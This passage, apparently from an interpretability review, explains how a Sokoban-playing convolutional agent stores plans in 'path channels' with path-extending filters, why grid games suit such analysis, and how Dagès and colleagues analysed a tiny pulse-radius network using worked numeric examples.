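In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined another network of the same design and found that they could read the plan directly from many single channels, without probes. For example, a strong response at a square in one channel means that a box on that square will go right. They call these path channels and count 59 of them among the network's 96 channels. Each channel can hold only one number per square, so when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, separate long-term channels store the later move until the first box has passed.

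When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps but left each step's new computation intact, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference. They also tried to change the agent's moves by editing channels according to their labels. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the channels that plan box moves and 53.2% for those that plan the agent's own moves. The agent-move channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. On the same test, probes worked in 82.5% of cases for box moves and 20.7% for the agent's own moves.

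Because the channels have clear meanings, the filters that connect them do too. One kind of filter copies a planned push one square forward, and another copies it one square back. Here is a simplified row with a box on square 2 and a target on square 6. The numbers show where the network plans to push a box to the right:

```
square                     1   2   3   4   5   6
starting points            0   1   0   0   1   0
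after copying both ways    1   1   1   1   1   1
after the stop signals     0   1   1   1   1   0
```

The network starts a path at the box and another at the square before the target, and in this example they meet after one step. Copying also spills onto squares 1 and 6, where a push to the right makes no sense. Other channels cancel the spill with negative values at targets and next to boxes. Walls also produce negative values, which the same copying filters carry back along a blocked path. This erases the path and lets another route take over. Other filters pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, so a path can turn a corner. These filters have smaller weights, which fits the agent's tendency to go straight when it can.

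Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to predict the effect of changing the weights, the strict standard that Olah and colleagues had proposed. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. Long paths tend to fade, so stronger copying filters should help on a larger board. Multiplying these filters by 1.4 allowed the agent to solve a 40 by 40 level. This was only one level, but making the change required knowing which weights to adjust and in which direction.

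Taufeeque and colleagues say they "partially" reverse-engineered the network. They could not label 21 channels, but they found path channels and copying filters in four more networks trained from different random starts.

### Why these agents are favourable cases

In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends mainly on the squares next to it, and a 3 by 3 filter covers exactly those. The network never shrinks its feature maps, so each position stands for the same square from the first layer to the last. The maze network's feature maps match the maze's squares less closely, because the maps are 16 by 16 and the maze is 25 by 25.

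Photographs lack this correspondence. A position in a late feature map of ResNet-50 may depend on most of the image, and an object can appear at any size and cover any number of positions. Interpretations are also easy to check in the games, because researchers can play a game to the end and see which squares the agent crossed. Nobody has a comparable list of the correct intermediate steps for recognising a bedroom.

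The grid also lets probes use fewer weights. Bush and colleagues' smaller probes have 160 weights, 32 for each of five possible answers, and apply the same weights to every square. If a fully connected layer stored the same plan in 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 units, a researcher would not know which units belonged to which square. Each square would need a separate probe that reads the whole layer, for a total of 64 × 5 × 2,048 = 655,360 weights. Such probes might still find a plan, but none of these studies tested a fully connected agent.

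### A small network that was hard to explain

Dagès, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein (2023) found that a convolutional design did not make even a tiny network easy to interpret. In *From Compass and Ruler to Convolution and Nonlinearity*, they trained a network to estimate the radius (half the width) of a uniform pulse in the middle of a row of 32 brightness values. The network has one filter of five weights, a bias, a ReLU, a fully connected layer with one weight per position, and a final bias, for 39 parameters in all. They chose convolution over a fully connected first layer "to improve interpretability". They used five weights in the filter because three seemed too inflexible and more than five might be too complex to interpret.

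The filter was easy to interpret because it detects edges by measuring changes in brightness. But Dagès and colleagues could not tell what its bias was for, or why the fully connected layer had the weights it did. It was also unclear why the network worked for bright pulses on a dark background but failed when some pulses were dark on a bright background.

The difficulty is that an edge response grows with contrast, while the radius does not depend on contrast. Their analysis showed that the bias solves this problem. A smaller example with invented weights shows how. Take eight pixels with a pulse of radius 2 in the middle and the filter (−1, 1), which fits in seven positions:

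```
position                         1     2     3     4     5     6     7
filter, pulse of brightness 1    0     1     0     0     0    −1     0
after a bias of 0.5 and ReLU    0.5   1.5   0.5   0.5   0.5    0    0.5
same, pulse of brightness 3     0.5   3.5   0.5   0.5   0.5    0    0.5
fully connected weights          0     0     0     0     2     0    −2
```

The left edge gives a peak whose height depends on contrast, but the peak doesn't affect the output because the fully connected layer's weights are zero on the left half. The right edge gives a gap that always has the same depth, because ReLU cuts off everything below zero. The falling weights on the right turn the position of the gap into a number. With a final bias of 2, the output for both pulses is 2, which is the correct radius. For a pulse of radius 1 or 3, the gap moves to position 5 or 7 and the output is 1 or 3.

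For a dark pulse, the edges change places, so the gap is in the half that the network doesn't use and the peak is in the right half. In this example, a dark pulse of radius 1 would give an output of 4 at the lower contrast and 8 at the higher one. Dagès and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, no choice of weights lets this design handle both kinds of pulse. A second convolutional layer would solve the problem.

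The network measures the radius with a gap that exists only because of how the filter, the bias and ReLU work together, so the filter alone doesn't show it. Dagès and colleagues had to derive it mathematically. The fully connected weights did not help at first either, although a person can plot them in order. The Sokoban network is far larger, but its maps show planned moves that a player would recognise.

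The trained weights resembled the derived ones but did not match them exactly. Dagès and colleagues attributed the difference mostly to simplifying assumptions in their analysis. They then trained a similar network to estimate the radius of a bright disc in an image. Again, its filter was a plain edge detector and its fully connected weights were hard to understand. They concluded that the network combines two methods, locating the edge along one direction from the centre and measuring about a quarter of the disc's perimeter. Adding more filters helped with the mix of bright and dark shapes, but they found the resulting networks too complex to analyse in the same way.
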